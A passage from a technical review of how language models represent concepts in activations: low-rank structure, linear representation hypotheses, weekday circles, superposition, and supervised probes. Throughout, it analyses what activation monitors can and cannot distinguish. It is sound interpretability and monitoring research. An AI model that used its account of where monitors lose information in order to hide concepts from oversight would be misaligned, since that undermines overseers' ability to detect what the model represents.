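| OLMo-1b reading only the last five tokens | 17.77 |

In the third row, weights that reproduce the target's next-token scores work well for the first token but badly after that, so the softmax bottleneck alone does not explain the dependence between whole rows.

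In another version of the experiment, Golowich and colleagues turned all the other histories into nonsense by shuffling tokens among them, and did the same to the futures they used to find the weights. The divergence rose to 4.95, still below the 6.55 of the earlier checkpoint in that run. For one target prompt about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, a continuation built entirely from the nonsense text had the station broadcasting to Tulsa, which is also in Oklahoma.

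LinGen needs some access to the target prompt, because finding the weights requires running the model on that prompt followed by thousands of futures. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different model could supply the weights, because the dependencies between rows are similar across models, but leave this to future work. LinGen also draws on 40,000 histories, so its success doesn't show how much a few dozen dimensions would preserve.

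Their theorems cover the idealised case in which the rank is exactly low. A model has logit rank $d$ if no table of this kind, for any histories and futures, has rank above $d$. They prove that such a model is equivalent to a simple one that keeps a state of $d$ numbers, computes its next-token scores linearly from that state, and after each token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. They also give an algorithm that learns a close copy of such a model by querying its scores. The number of queries grows only polynomially with $d$, the vocabulary size, the text length and the desired accuracy. Learning from sampled text alone is computationally hard in the worst case, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

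The equivalence means that a state of $d$ numbers would be enough to produce the same text. The original model's activations can have many more dimensions, and the theorem does not require them to resemble this simple state.

### Activations and fine-tuning updates

Low-rank activations don't imply low-rank outputs, because the layers between them are not linear. For example, the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) have rank 1. If a layer replaces the second number with the square of the first, they become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which have rank 2.

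*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that, in real models, a few dimensions of the activations have disproportionately large variance, often linked to how common a token is. An effective rank computed from raw activations can therefore be low for reasons that have little to do with concepts. Activations may also be low rank only locally, with one small set of directions for animals and another for colours.

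Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data. A popular method called LoRA restricts the weight updates to low rank. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product $BA$, where $A$ reduces the incoming activation to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them again. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The update has rank at most 16, but $W + BA$ normally has full rank, so the activations do not pass through a 16-dimensional bottleneck.

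A low-rank update can also be specific to one concept. At $r = 1$ the update adds $b\,(a \cdot h)$ to the output, so when the activation $h$ has a component along $a$, the output moves along the single direction $b$. If $b$ is the emerald direction, the update adds emerald and no other green. The rank limits how many independent changes one update can make, which would matter if training had to fit thirty colours into the same few directions. A monitor would face that limit if it read the difference between the original and fine-tuned models immediately after a changed matrix, but later layers can spread the difference over many more directions. Zhao and Zhong computed the effective rank of a different object, a table of how traits transfer between models.

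### Concepts in low-variance directions

A projection does the most harm when the concepts lie in the directions it discards. Acharya and colleagues looked for this pattern in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense. For each concept, they subtracted one word's final-layer activations from the other's in each pair, then averaged the differences.

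They then compared these concept directions with the unembedding matrix, which they broke into perpendicular directions ordered by how much the matrix's token vectors vary along each one. Moving an activation changes the next-token scores a great deal along high-variance directions and barely at all along low-variance ones.

One way to locate a concept is to add up directions, starting with the highest-variance one, until they contain half of the concept vector's squared length. Averaged over all models, the directions needed for the 27 concepts held 92.6% of the total variance, compared with 75.8% for random vectors. In Qwen3-8B the figure for concepts rounds to 100.0%, so about half of a typical concept vector's squared length lay in directions that together held less than 0.1% of the variance.

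The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In two small Llama 3.2 models, there was almost no difference between concepts and random vectors, and in OLMoE-1B-7B, concepts lay in higher-variance directions than random vectors did.

Subtracting one word's activation from another's might also produce the pattern artificially, because it cancels whatever the two words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with linear probes and with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. They summarised each result in a score that is negative when a vector leans towards low variance. The sparse autoencoder scores ranged from −0.19 to −0.28 in three models. The probes scored −0.167 in one model and −0.185 in another, Qwen2.5-3B. But random vectors also score below zero, at −0.175 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the probe result for that model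 is almost no evidence of the pattern.

Acharya and colleagues originally set out to test whether the directions of the unembedding matrix help carry a concept from one language to another. Their method rescales a concept vector according to the variances of the first language's matrix, rotates it, and undoes the rescaling with the second language's matrix. As a control, which they call a matched-spectrum test, they built fake matrices with the same variances but random directions. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, the method beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time with the real matrices and 51.0% with the fake ones (p = 0.95), so the real directions gave no measurable advantage. This null result is about transfer between languages and neither supports nor undermines the finding about low variance.

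If a monitor kept only the directions that hold 90% of the variance, it would lose more than half of the squared length of the vector for a concept at the average position. Two concepts separated along that vector would then be less than 71% as far apart as before. In the noise model used earlier, this would raise an error rate of 2.3% to at least 7.9%.

Such a monitor would have to rank directions by their variance in the unembedding matrix, but researchers who compress activations usually rank them by the variance of the activations, which Acharya and colleagues say they did not test. Their result is more relevant to monitors that read next-token scores, because those scores respond only weakly to low-variance directions. It also shows that a concept's position can depend on which vectors are measured. When Acharya and colleagues took the same kind of word pairs and subtracted the tokens'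 own vectors in the unembedding matrix, the differences tended to lie in high-variance directions in all four models they checked.

One of their experiments measures how much accuracy is lost when activations are projected onto fewer directions. It used classifiers to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in eight models. Accuracy was 78% to 86% with all dimensions, 55% to 64% with only the tenth of directions that had the highest variance, and 51% to 63% with only the lowest tenth. The highest-variance tenth did better in six models, by at most about 5 percentage points, and worse in two. "Syntax shouts" is therefore a modest tendency, and keeping only a tenth of the directions lowers accuracy far more than the choice between the two tenths does.

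### The part of an activation that a model can put into words

A monitor might instead keep only the part of an activation that the model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, measures the size of that part. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would alter the final layer at the same position and later ones, average this over 1,000 prompts, and find the direction that would most raise each token's score. Comparing an activation with these directions gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

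In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once. Together they explained less than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The researchers also built concept vectors from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. The verbalizable part made up only 6% to 7% of these vectors.

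That small part largely determines what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then replaced that item's vector with another's. Swapping only the verbalizable parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remaining 93% or so, scaled to the same size, did this in 5% of trials.

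A part of an activation can be small without being low rank. There are more of these directions than the activation has dimensions, and in the middle layers they spread over most of the space. Only about 25 are active at a time, but which 25 depends on the text. If a vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and every choice of 25 were equally likely, the choice alone would carry about 330 bits, while naming one of 1,000 concepts takes only 10. Related words tend to be active together, so the true figure must be much lower. Even so, this selection differs from a fixed projection to 25 dimensions, which would discard the same directions for every text.

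A monitor that read only this part would miss information that the model uses but is not ready to state. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

The readings can also look like regions of concept space. After the model had read the word "shark", the list included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the list was mostly animal words, including some the model had not yet read. A monitor that treated every listed word as present would identify the category correctly but wrongly report many of the animals.

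The directions can still separate members of one category. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answered 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that depended on an unstated intermediate concept, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. In Sonnet 4.5, the answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer 70% of the time.

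## What do the linear representation hypotheses predict?

"The linear representation hypothesis" refers to several claims, which differ on where a model places its concepts and therefore on which concepts a projection would merge.

### One direction per concept

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three meanings researchers give to "linear representation". The first is that a concept has a shared direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector to an activation can change the concept without changing others.

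In one version of the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is anything that can change on its own, such as the gender of a noun or the language of a text. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. If each has its own direction, the four words sit at the corners of a parallelogram. A projection that deletes the language direction merges "king" with "roi", so a monitor would recover the meaning but not the language. Deleting the gender direction instead merges "king" with "queen". This version of the hypothesis therefore predicts the loss of an attribute, and whether the merged words form a region depends on which attribute is lost.

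To ask whether two directions are perpendicular, a researcher needs an inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number and so fixes lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one choice among many, and training doesn't single it out. A model scores token $y$ after text $x$ by the dot product of the final activation $\lambda(x)$ with the token's vector $\gamma(y)$. Multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every activation by $A^{-\top}$, and each score stays the same:

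$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1}A\,\gamma = \lambda^\top\gamma.$$

The angles between token vectors generally change. Training depends only on the probabilities computed from the scores, so it cannot select one set of angles over another.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the inner product by its meaning. If $\bar\gamma_W$ is the direction of concept $W$ among the token vectors, a causal inner product is one for which

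$$\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = 0 \quad\text{for every causally separable pair } W, Z.$$

To find such an inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, barely helps predict whether it refers to a woman. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. They admit they have no principle for setting these numbers and take the simplest choice, $\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

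This choice rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, which is called whitening. Whitening complicates the argument from low rank, because the vocabulary as a whole no longer has directions of greatest variation to keep. A smaller set of words, such as thirty colours, could still vary more in some directions than in others.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but there was visible overlap among ten concepts about verbs and among four pairs of languages.

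Part of that overlap follows from how the concepts are defined, so the full overlap can't be taken as evidence that similar concepts crowd together. Each concept is a difference between two languages, and "English to French" and "French to German" both contain French. Even if the three languages sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three vectors of their length can be, those two differences would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 in absolute value.

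### Hierarchies at right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) extends the account to the many concepts that have no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It requires that adding the animal vector make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of, say, a mammal and a bird. It follows that all animal words, including "cat" and "dog", have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words have a dot product of zero.

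A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} then becomes a polytope, the solid shape with those four vectors as its corners. The main theorem concerns levels of a hierarchy. Writing $\bar\ell_w$ for the vector of feature $w$,

$$\bar\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \bar\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \bar\ell_{\text{animal}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \bar\ell_{\text{dog}} - \bar\ell_{\text{cat}}.$$

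Suppose "animal" is at (3, 0, 0), "dog" at (3, 1, 0) and "cat" at (3, 0, 1). Projecting onto the first axis sends both "dog" and "cat" to (3, 0, 0), so the monitor can detect an animal but not which one. It recovers only the region of concept space that contains both.

The theorem allows other outcomes too. Dropping the first number instead leaves the dog at (0, 1, 0) and the cat at (0, 0, 1). A reader who can still identify the dog can infer that it is an animal, so only the concept of an unspecified animal is lost. More is lost if the surviving direction is shared by many categories. For example, a monitor left with only a male–female direction could not tell a bull from a king.

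Right angles make it possible for a signal to lose an animal's species while still identifying it as an animal, but they don't guarantee that a low-rank signal will do so. That prediction also requires an ordering of the directions by strength, like the coarse-to-fine ordering that Nava and Wyart derived from word co-occurrence. Even their ordering has ties. In their tree of organisms, the split between birds and fish is exactly as strong as the split between flowers and trees, so a cut that keeps three directions keeps an arbitrary mixture of those two splits, determined by noise in the data. Nava and Wyart also argue that the right angles are only approximate, and that they come from word statistics and need no special mechanism for hierarchies.

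Park and colleagues' evidence for the right angles uses 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, held-out members of the noun categories scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words.

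The right angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality and the polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. A related post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reports that the method makes joy perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Random collections of words gave the same result.

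A short calculation shows how this can happen. Give every word an independent random vector with mean zero and expected squared length $s$. Let "animal" be the average over $n$ words and "mammal" the average over $m$ of those same words. The expected dot product of the two averages is $s/n$, which is also the expected squared length of the animal average. The animal vector is therefore perpendicular, on average, to the mammal vector minus the animal vector, even though the word vectors contain no meaning. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but their word lists are nested in the same way. I put more weight on the held-out words, because with random vectors an unseen animal would not be expected to score near 1.

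All of this applies to the final layer and to concepts that fit in one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this framework cannot handle "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", and proposes a linear method for intermediate layers, where most monitors read activations.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place might be statistically independent, and breeds of dog, each with its own axis, never occur together.

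Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders. They grouped learned directions that had high cosine similarity and inspected the activations reconstructed from each group. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months. A circle lies in a plane, so Engels and colleagues still call the feature linear in the sense that it occupies a small linear subspace, although it isn't a single direction.

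If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero, they are about 51 degrees apart. Projecting them onto one axis keeps only one of the two columns below.

| Day | Cosine axis | Sine axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
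| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

On the cosine axis, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Of these pairs, only Thursday and Friday are neighbours on the circle. Wednesday and Saturday are as far apart on it as two days can be, and averaging cannot separate them after this projection. The sine axis keeps all seven days distinct, and its closest pairs, Tuesday with Wednesday and Saturday with Sunday, are neighbours. Projecting onto a line through the centre merges days only if the line also passes through one of the days. There are seven such lines, and each merges three pairs.

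The encoding here is geometric, since adjacent days have adjacent vectors. Projecting the vectors to rank one can still confuse days that are not adjacent.

A complication in the real data helps the case for regions. In the groups that Engels and colleagues found, the direction of greatest variation usually tracked intensity, and the circle appeared in the second and third directions. A monitor that kept only the leading direction could detect that some day of the week was present, but not which one. With two directions, it would also have one axis of the circle and might group the days into odd pairs, such as Wednesday with Saturday. With three, it would have the whole circle and could recover the exact day.

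Even without projection, the circular arrangement affects which mistakes a monitor makes when there is noise. On a circle, it would mostly mistake Tuesday for Monday or Wednesday. If the seven days were instead the corners of a regular simplex, which are all equally far apart, its mistakes about Tuesday would spread evenly over the other six days.

### Superposition and correlated concepts

Superposition lets a model store more features than it has dimensions, but this causes the interference described earlier. Engels and colleagues state a version in which the directions of any two features overlap by at most a small amount $\delta$, and they generalise it to features that each occupy a small subspace. Neither bound depends on what the features mean, so a monitor may still raise false alarms on unrelated concepts.

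That picture rests on toy models whose features are mostly uncorrelated, but words in real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on passages of Wikipedia. They removed common words such as prepositions, then represented each passage as a list of ones and zeros marking which of the 10,000 most frequent remaining words it contained. The networks learned to compress this list into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. In this setup the researchers know the true features, which nobody knows for a language model.

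When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can improve reconstruction. Passages that contain "December" often contain "Christmas", so if the two directions overlap, the presence of one word helps reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. With only 200 numbers to represent the 10,000 words, the word vectors formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

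Storing 10,000 words along directions of length about 1, and filtering out the interference afterwards, takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while projecting the list onto its 200 leading directions takes 200. A tight bottleneck or a penalty on weights therefore pushes the network towards a low-rank solution in which related words lie together. This is the closest the superposition literature comes to inferring from low rank that monitors recover regions of concept space, but the low rank acts while the network is learning where to put its concepts, not when a monitor reads them.

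The regions it produces group words that occur together, which is not quite the same as grouping them by meaning. "Christmas" and "December" occur together, but one is a holiday and the other a month. In real passages the network reconstructed the word "Beatles" fairly well, with more than half of its variance explained, but it hardly reconstructed the word at all when "Beatles" was the only word in the list. The reconstruction had relied on other words that tend to occur with it. A monitor that reads such a representation linearly might report "Beatles" for a passage that contains those words but not the name. The network avoids many of these errors with a non-linear step that sets weak signals to zero.

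In the same experiments, one-dimensional features formed circles. Each month had its own on-off feature and its own direction, but the twelve directions formed a circle because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. A linear decoder could still recover the months, explaining 98% of their variance.

In an artificial version with 12 features and circular correlations, the encoding reflected similarity between features less closely as the number of dimensions increased. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten, it placed anti-correlated features at opposite ends of a shared line. A monitor that lost one of these lines would lose both features, which tend not to occur together. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

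A ring can also arise because a network's task requires a quantity. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that mark the presence of something from features that carry a value, such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no cities were correlated. The network developed two activation directions for the coordinates, and probes for them placed held-out cities correctly on the map. Keeping only those activation directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. A map or a circle in activations is therefore compatible with either explanation. It is still uncertain whether the first explanation applies to language models, since these networks were given only lists of words, without order or grammar.

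### Nearness needs a metric

Each of these accounts relies on vectors being close or perpendicular, but the freedom to multiply by $A$ means that both properties can change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes to the vectors count as mere changes of description. (A group action is such a set of allowed changes.) All invertible linear maps preserve exact rank and the span of a set of vectors, but only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform changes of scale preserve cosine similarity, nearest neighbours and effective rank.

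The colour plane from earlier shows the difference. Multiplying its first coordinate by 0.2 and its second by 5 moves light green from (1, 0.2) to (0.2, 1), dark green from (1, −0.2) to (0.2, −1), light red from (−1, 0.2) to (−0.2, 1) and dark red from (−1, −0.2) to (−0.2, −1).

| How distance is measured | Two shades of one colour | Two colours of one shade |
|---|---|---|
| original coordinates | 0.4 | 2 |
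| new coordinates | 2 | 0.4 |
| causal inner product, in either | 2 | 2 |

The change of coordinates leaves the rank at 2 and, in this example, the effective rank at about 1.2. But light green's nearest neighbour changes from dark green to light red. A researcher who kept only the leading direction would recover colour in the original coordinates and shade in the new ones.

The last row treats the four colours as the whole vocabulary and applies the formula of Park and colleagues, which has the advantage of giving the same result in both coordinate systems. The four colours form a square, with light green exactly as close to light red as to dark green, so under this metric the greens are not a region in this vocabulary.

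Rescaling the plane does not change what a linear probe can separate. The probe (1, 0) separates green from red in the original plane with scores of 1 and −1, and the probe (5, 0) gives the same scores in the new plane. The first number of a concept direction made by subtracting averages shrinks fivefold, while the probe's grows fivefold. Comparing these two kinds of vector by cosine similarity assumes a metric. Yao and colleagues note that researchers often make this comparison because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

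A monitor can avoid this problem by measuring distance in units of noise. Suppose the noise in the original plane has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. The change of coordinates rescales the noise too, to 0.04 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Colours are still 10 standard deviations apart and shades 2, so the pairwise errors don't change. The choice of coordinates therefore doesn't affect which concepts a full-rank reader confuses, but it does affect which ones a truncated reader confuses if someone chose the truncation by looking at variance.

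Yao and colleagues accept that the distances inside a trained model are facts about that particular set of weights, but argue that any broader claim requires showing that the distances stay stable across training runs. How much the geometry can change without affecting the output also depends on where the monitor reads. Inside an attention head, which compares tokens, two matrices can change in compensating ways without altering the output, so the angles between vectors there are partly arbitrary. These changes don't affect the activations passed between layers.

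### Making the hypothesis falsifiable

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. The weekday circle is among its counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

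Their remedy is to make the claim about one feature at a time. A researcher fixes the model, the place in the model, the feature $y$ and the distribution $D$ of texts, together with a measure of error $\mathcal{L}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

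where $h(x)$ is the activation. A separate claim is that the model uses the representation, and this requires an intervention: change the activation in a specified way and check that the output changes to match.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right up to 99% of the time. How often a relation occurs in the training data also matters. In two language models, common relations, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not.

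In these terms, "the monitor recovers the region and not the concept" means two claims about the same model, place and texts. The inequality holds when $y$ is the category, such as "a green", and fails when $y$ is the member, such as "emerald". Either claim could be false, and neither involves rank. The second claim applies only to linear readers. To say that the errors on emerald fall on *nearby* colours, rather than just on other colours, the researcher must add a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the activations, such as distance in WordNet or people's judgements of colour samples.

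## How precisely do methods that search for known concepts find them?

Exact recovery is most likely when a researcher chooses the concept in advance and trains a detector on labelled examples. Such detectors can be very accurate, but whether that accuracy shows they have found the exact concept depends on the negative examples (the texts without the concept). If every negative example for emerald is about tax law, a detector for green things in general will do just as well as one for emerald.

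### Detectors trained on labelled examples

One of the most accurate supervised methods comes from Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*. The work later appeared in the journal *Science*, as MIT News reported. The method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept, and has four steps:

1. At each layer, train a predictor $f$ on the activations of the prompts' last tokens. The predictor estimates the label of a new activation by comparing it with the labelled ones.
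2. Find the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive by computing
$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top,$$
where the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ is the direction in which a small change to activation $h_i$ alters the prediction fastest. Train the predictor again with $M$ as the measure of distance, and repeat.
3. Keep the leading eigenvectors of $M$, the directions of greatest sensitivity, as the layer's concept directions.
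4. Project each activation onto these directions at every layer, join the results into one list, and train a final predictor on that list.

The third step discards most of each activation, but the labels determine which directions it keeps. On HaluEval, a test of whether a text contains made-up claims, the method was right 93.8% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when asked to judge the same texts. An ordinary logistic probe on the best single layer reached 92.8%, only one percentage point less than the full method.

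A made-up answer can be about the same subject as a true one, so this is a harder test than telling emerald from tax law. But it covers only one property, so it doesn't show whether a detector would confuse that property with a similar one. Another test comes closer to showing this because it requires detectors to identify which of six kinds of query they are given, all likely to provoke made-up answers. The best detector was right 70.2% of the time, against 46.2% for GPT-4o. The drop from 93.8% may be partly due to the similarity of the six kinds, but this test also had far less training data and only 50 queries in each test set.

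In their revised abstract, Beaglehole and colleagues mention an analysis of hundreds of concepts, which measures how well concept directions steer models. The monitoring results in the abstract are for misaligned content such as hallucinations and toxic text. Even if a model can be steered towards hundreds of concepts, it does not follow that a monitor could tell each one from its nearest neighbour.

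*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 72 positive examples, in which a language model worked the concept into its answer to an instruction, and 72 negative ones. The paper compared difference in means, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and several other methods. Methods that build a direction from labelled activations, such as difference in means, detected concepts best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

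Every concept shared the same negative training examples, which were answers to general instructions. The evaluation added harder negatives, for which a language model listed words related to the concept, kept those with more than one meaning, and wrote texts that used a meaning unrelated to the concept. For emerald, such a text might mention the green on a golf course. A detector that responds to the word "green" in any sense would fail on that text, but one that responds to all green stones would pass, because the procedure does not deliberately include texts about other green stones such as jade.

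The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. In the toy space of the first section, the emerald direction (3, 0, 1) and the general green direction (1, 0, 0) both score the average emerald text above the average colourless one, so telling the two detectors apart would require a lime text.

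Training a detector on near neighbours solves that problem, but the detector then can't tell whether a text is about a green thing at all. Subtracting the lime activation (5, 2, 1) from the emerald average (5, 2, 3) gives the direction (0, 0, 2), along which emerald scores 6 and lime scores 2. A cut-off at 4 separates them, but the colourless average (2, 2, 2) scores exactly 4. To identify emerald in ordinary text, a monitor would need both directions, one for the green region and one for emerald within it.

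Wu and colleagues note that choosing among many concepts can be turned into many yes-or-no questions. This tests precision only if the texts about each concept serve as negatives for the others. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) distinguish two properties a concept's subspace can have. Containment means that the concept is fully represented inside the subspace and not outside it. Disentanglement means that the subspace is isolated from other concepts. A subspace for emerald that also carried lime and jade could satisfy containment but not disentanglement.

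Wu and colleagues give a text the score of its highest-scoring token. *SuperActivators* (2025) supports this choice, reporting that only the extreme tail of a concept's scores is reliable. In one example from a model that reads images, ordinary scores also appeared for concepts that the image didn't contain.

### Assigning an activation to a region

Some methods build the two-part description of region and member into their model of activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of factor analyzers, which treats activation space as overlapping clouds, each with a centre and a few directions in which it is stretched.

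The centre of cloud $k$ is a vector $\mu_k$, and the columns of a matrix $W_k$ are its directions of stretch. Every cloud has the same background noise, with covariance $\Psi$. To describe an activation $x$, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the probability that $x$ came from each cloud. This depends on how common the cloud is and how well its centre and shape fit $x$.
2. Take the most probable cloud and subtract its centre, which leaves the offset $x - \mu_k$.
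3. Estimate the activation's position along the cloud's own directions:
$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k).$$
4. Approximate the activation as $\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k$.

In the colour plane, for example, a model could have one cloud centred at (1, 0) for greens and another at (−1, 0) for reds, both stretched by 0.2 along the shade axis, with noise of 0.2 in each direction. Light green at (1, 0.2) belongs to the green cloud with odds of more than $10^{21}$ to one. Its offset from the centre is (0, 0.2) and its local coordinate is 0.5, so the approximation is (1, 0.1). The offset shrinks by half because noise accounts for half of the variation in shade in this model. Dark green becomes (1, −0.1), so the two greens remain distinct. A monitor that only identified the cloud would report "green" for both.

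Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds, each with ten directions, to 100 million activations at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The activations in one cloud are therefore close to low rank, but there is no single bottleneck for all concepts. Together, 8,000 clouds have 80,000 directions, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B.

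Some clouds covered a broad theme, and others covered a single word in different contexts. Moving activations to the centre of one broad cloud made the model favour words for genres, such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance". Moving them from there along one of the cloud's directions made it favour "fantasy" and "realms", and another direction made it favour "detective" and "spy". In this cloud, the centre represents the broad theme and the offset from it represents finer detail. As the number of clouds increased, most of Gemma's became narrow, but most of Llama's were still broad even with 32,000.

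Clouds that were close in activation space often had related themes, but not always. In a sample of 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. The other 39% shared a theme with none of them.

An experiment on localization, the search for the part of an activation that controls a particular fact, tested what the centres alone contain. The researchers changed only the selected part and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. Three of the facts were an entity's continent, country and language. The fourth was a pointer, the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For Gemma-2-2B the scores, in percent, were:

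| Fact | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture, centres and offsets | Mixture, centres only | Best supervised method in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| Language | 59 | 64 | 64 | 70 |
| Country | 56 | 60 | 59 | 68 |
| Pointer | 65 | 80 | 39 | 92 |

Removing the offsets hardly affected the first three facts, but it halved the score for the pointer. So whether a monitor could rely on the region alone depends on what it has to report. The supervised method, which learns its directions from labelled examples, scored 92% on the pointer, so the signal was neither weak nor unrecoverable, but a reader that kept only the centres would still miss it.

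Country is a finer distinction than continent. The centres carried as much information about country as the full mixture did, though neither score was high. All five methods did better on continents than on countries in both models. This fits the idea that coarse facts are easier to find, but it could also be because there are fewer continents to confuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full mixture scored 82% for continent, 67% for language, 63% for country and 71% for the pointer.

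Shafran and colleagues also compared how the two methods rebuild an activation. A sparse autoencoder adds up many features, while the mixture uses one centre and one offset. By their measure, which gives larger parts more weight, 96% of the mixture's reconstruction was interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. But the criteria differed. For a sparse autoencoder, the published description of each feature had to fit the text. For the mixture's offsets, graduate students judged whether the activation's neighbours inside the cloud had something in common that distant members lacked. An offset could pass that test by placing an activation among similar ones, without identifying the exact concept.

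The steering results also concern regions. The researchers moved activations towards a centre while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the centre's theme and how fluent it was. The median combined score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Prompting still did better. Using more clouds, each covering a smaller region, brought no consistent gain.

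### A subspace for animals

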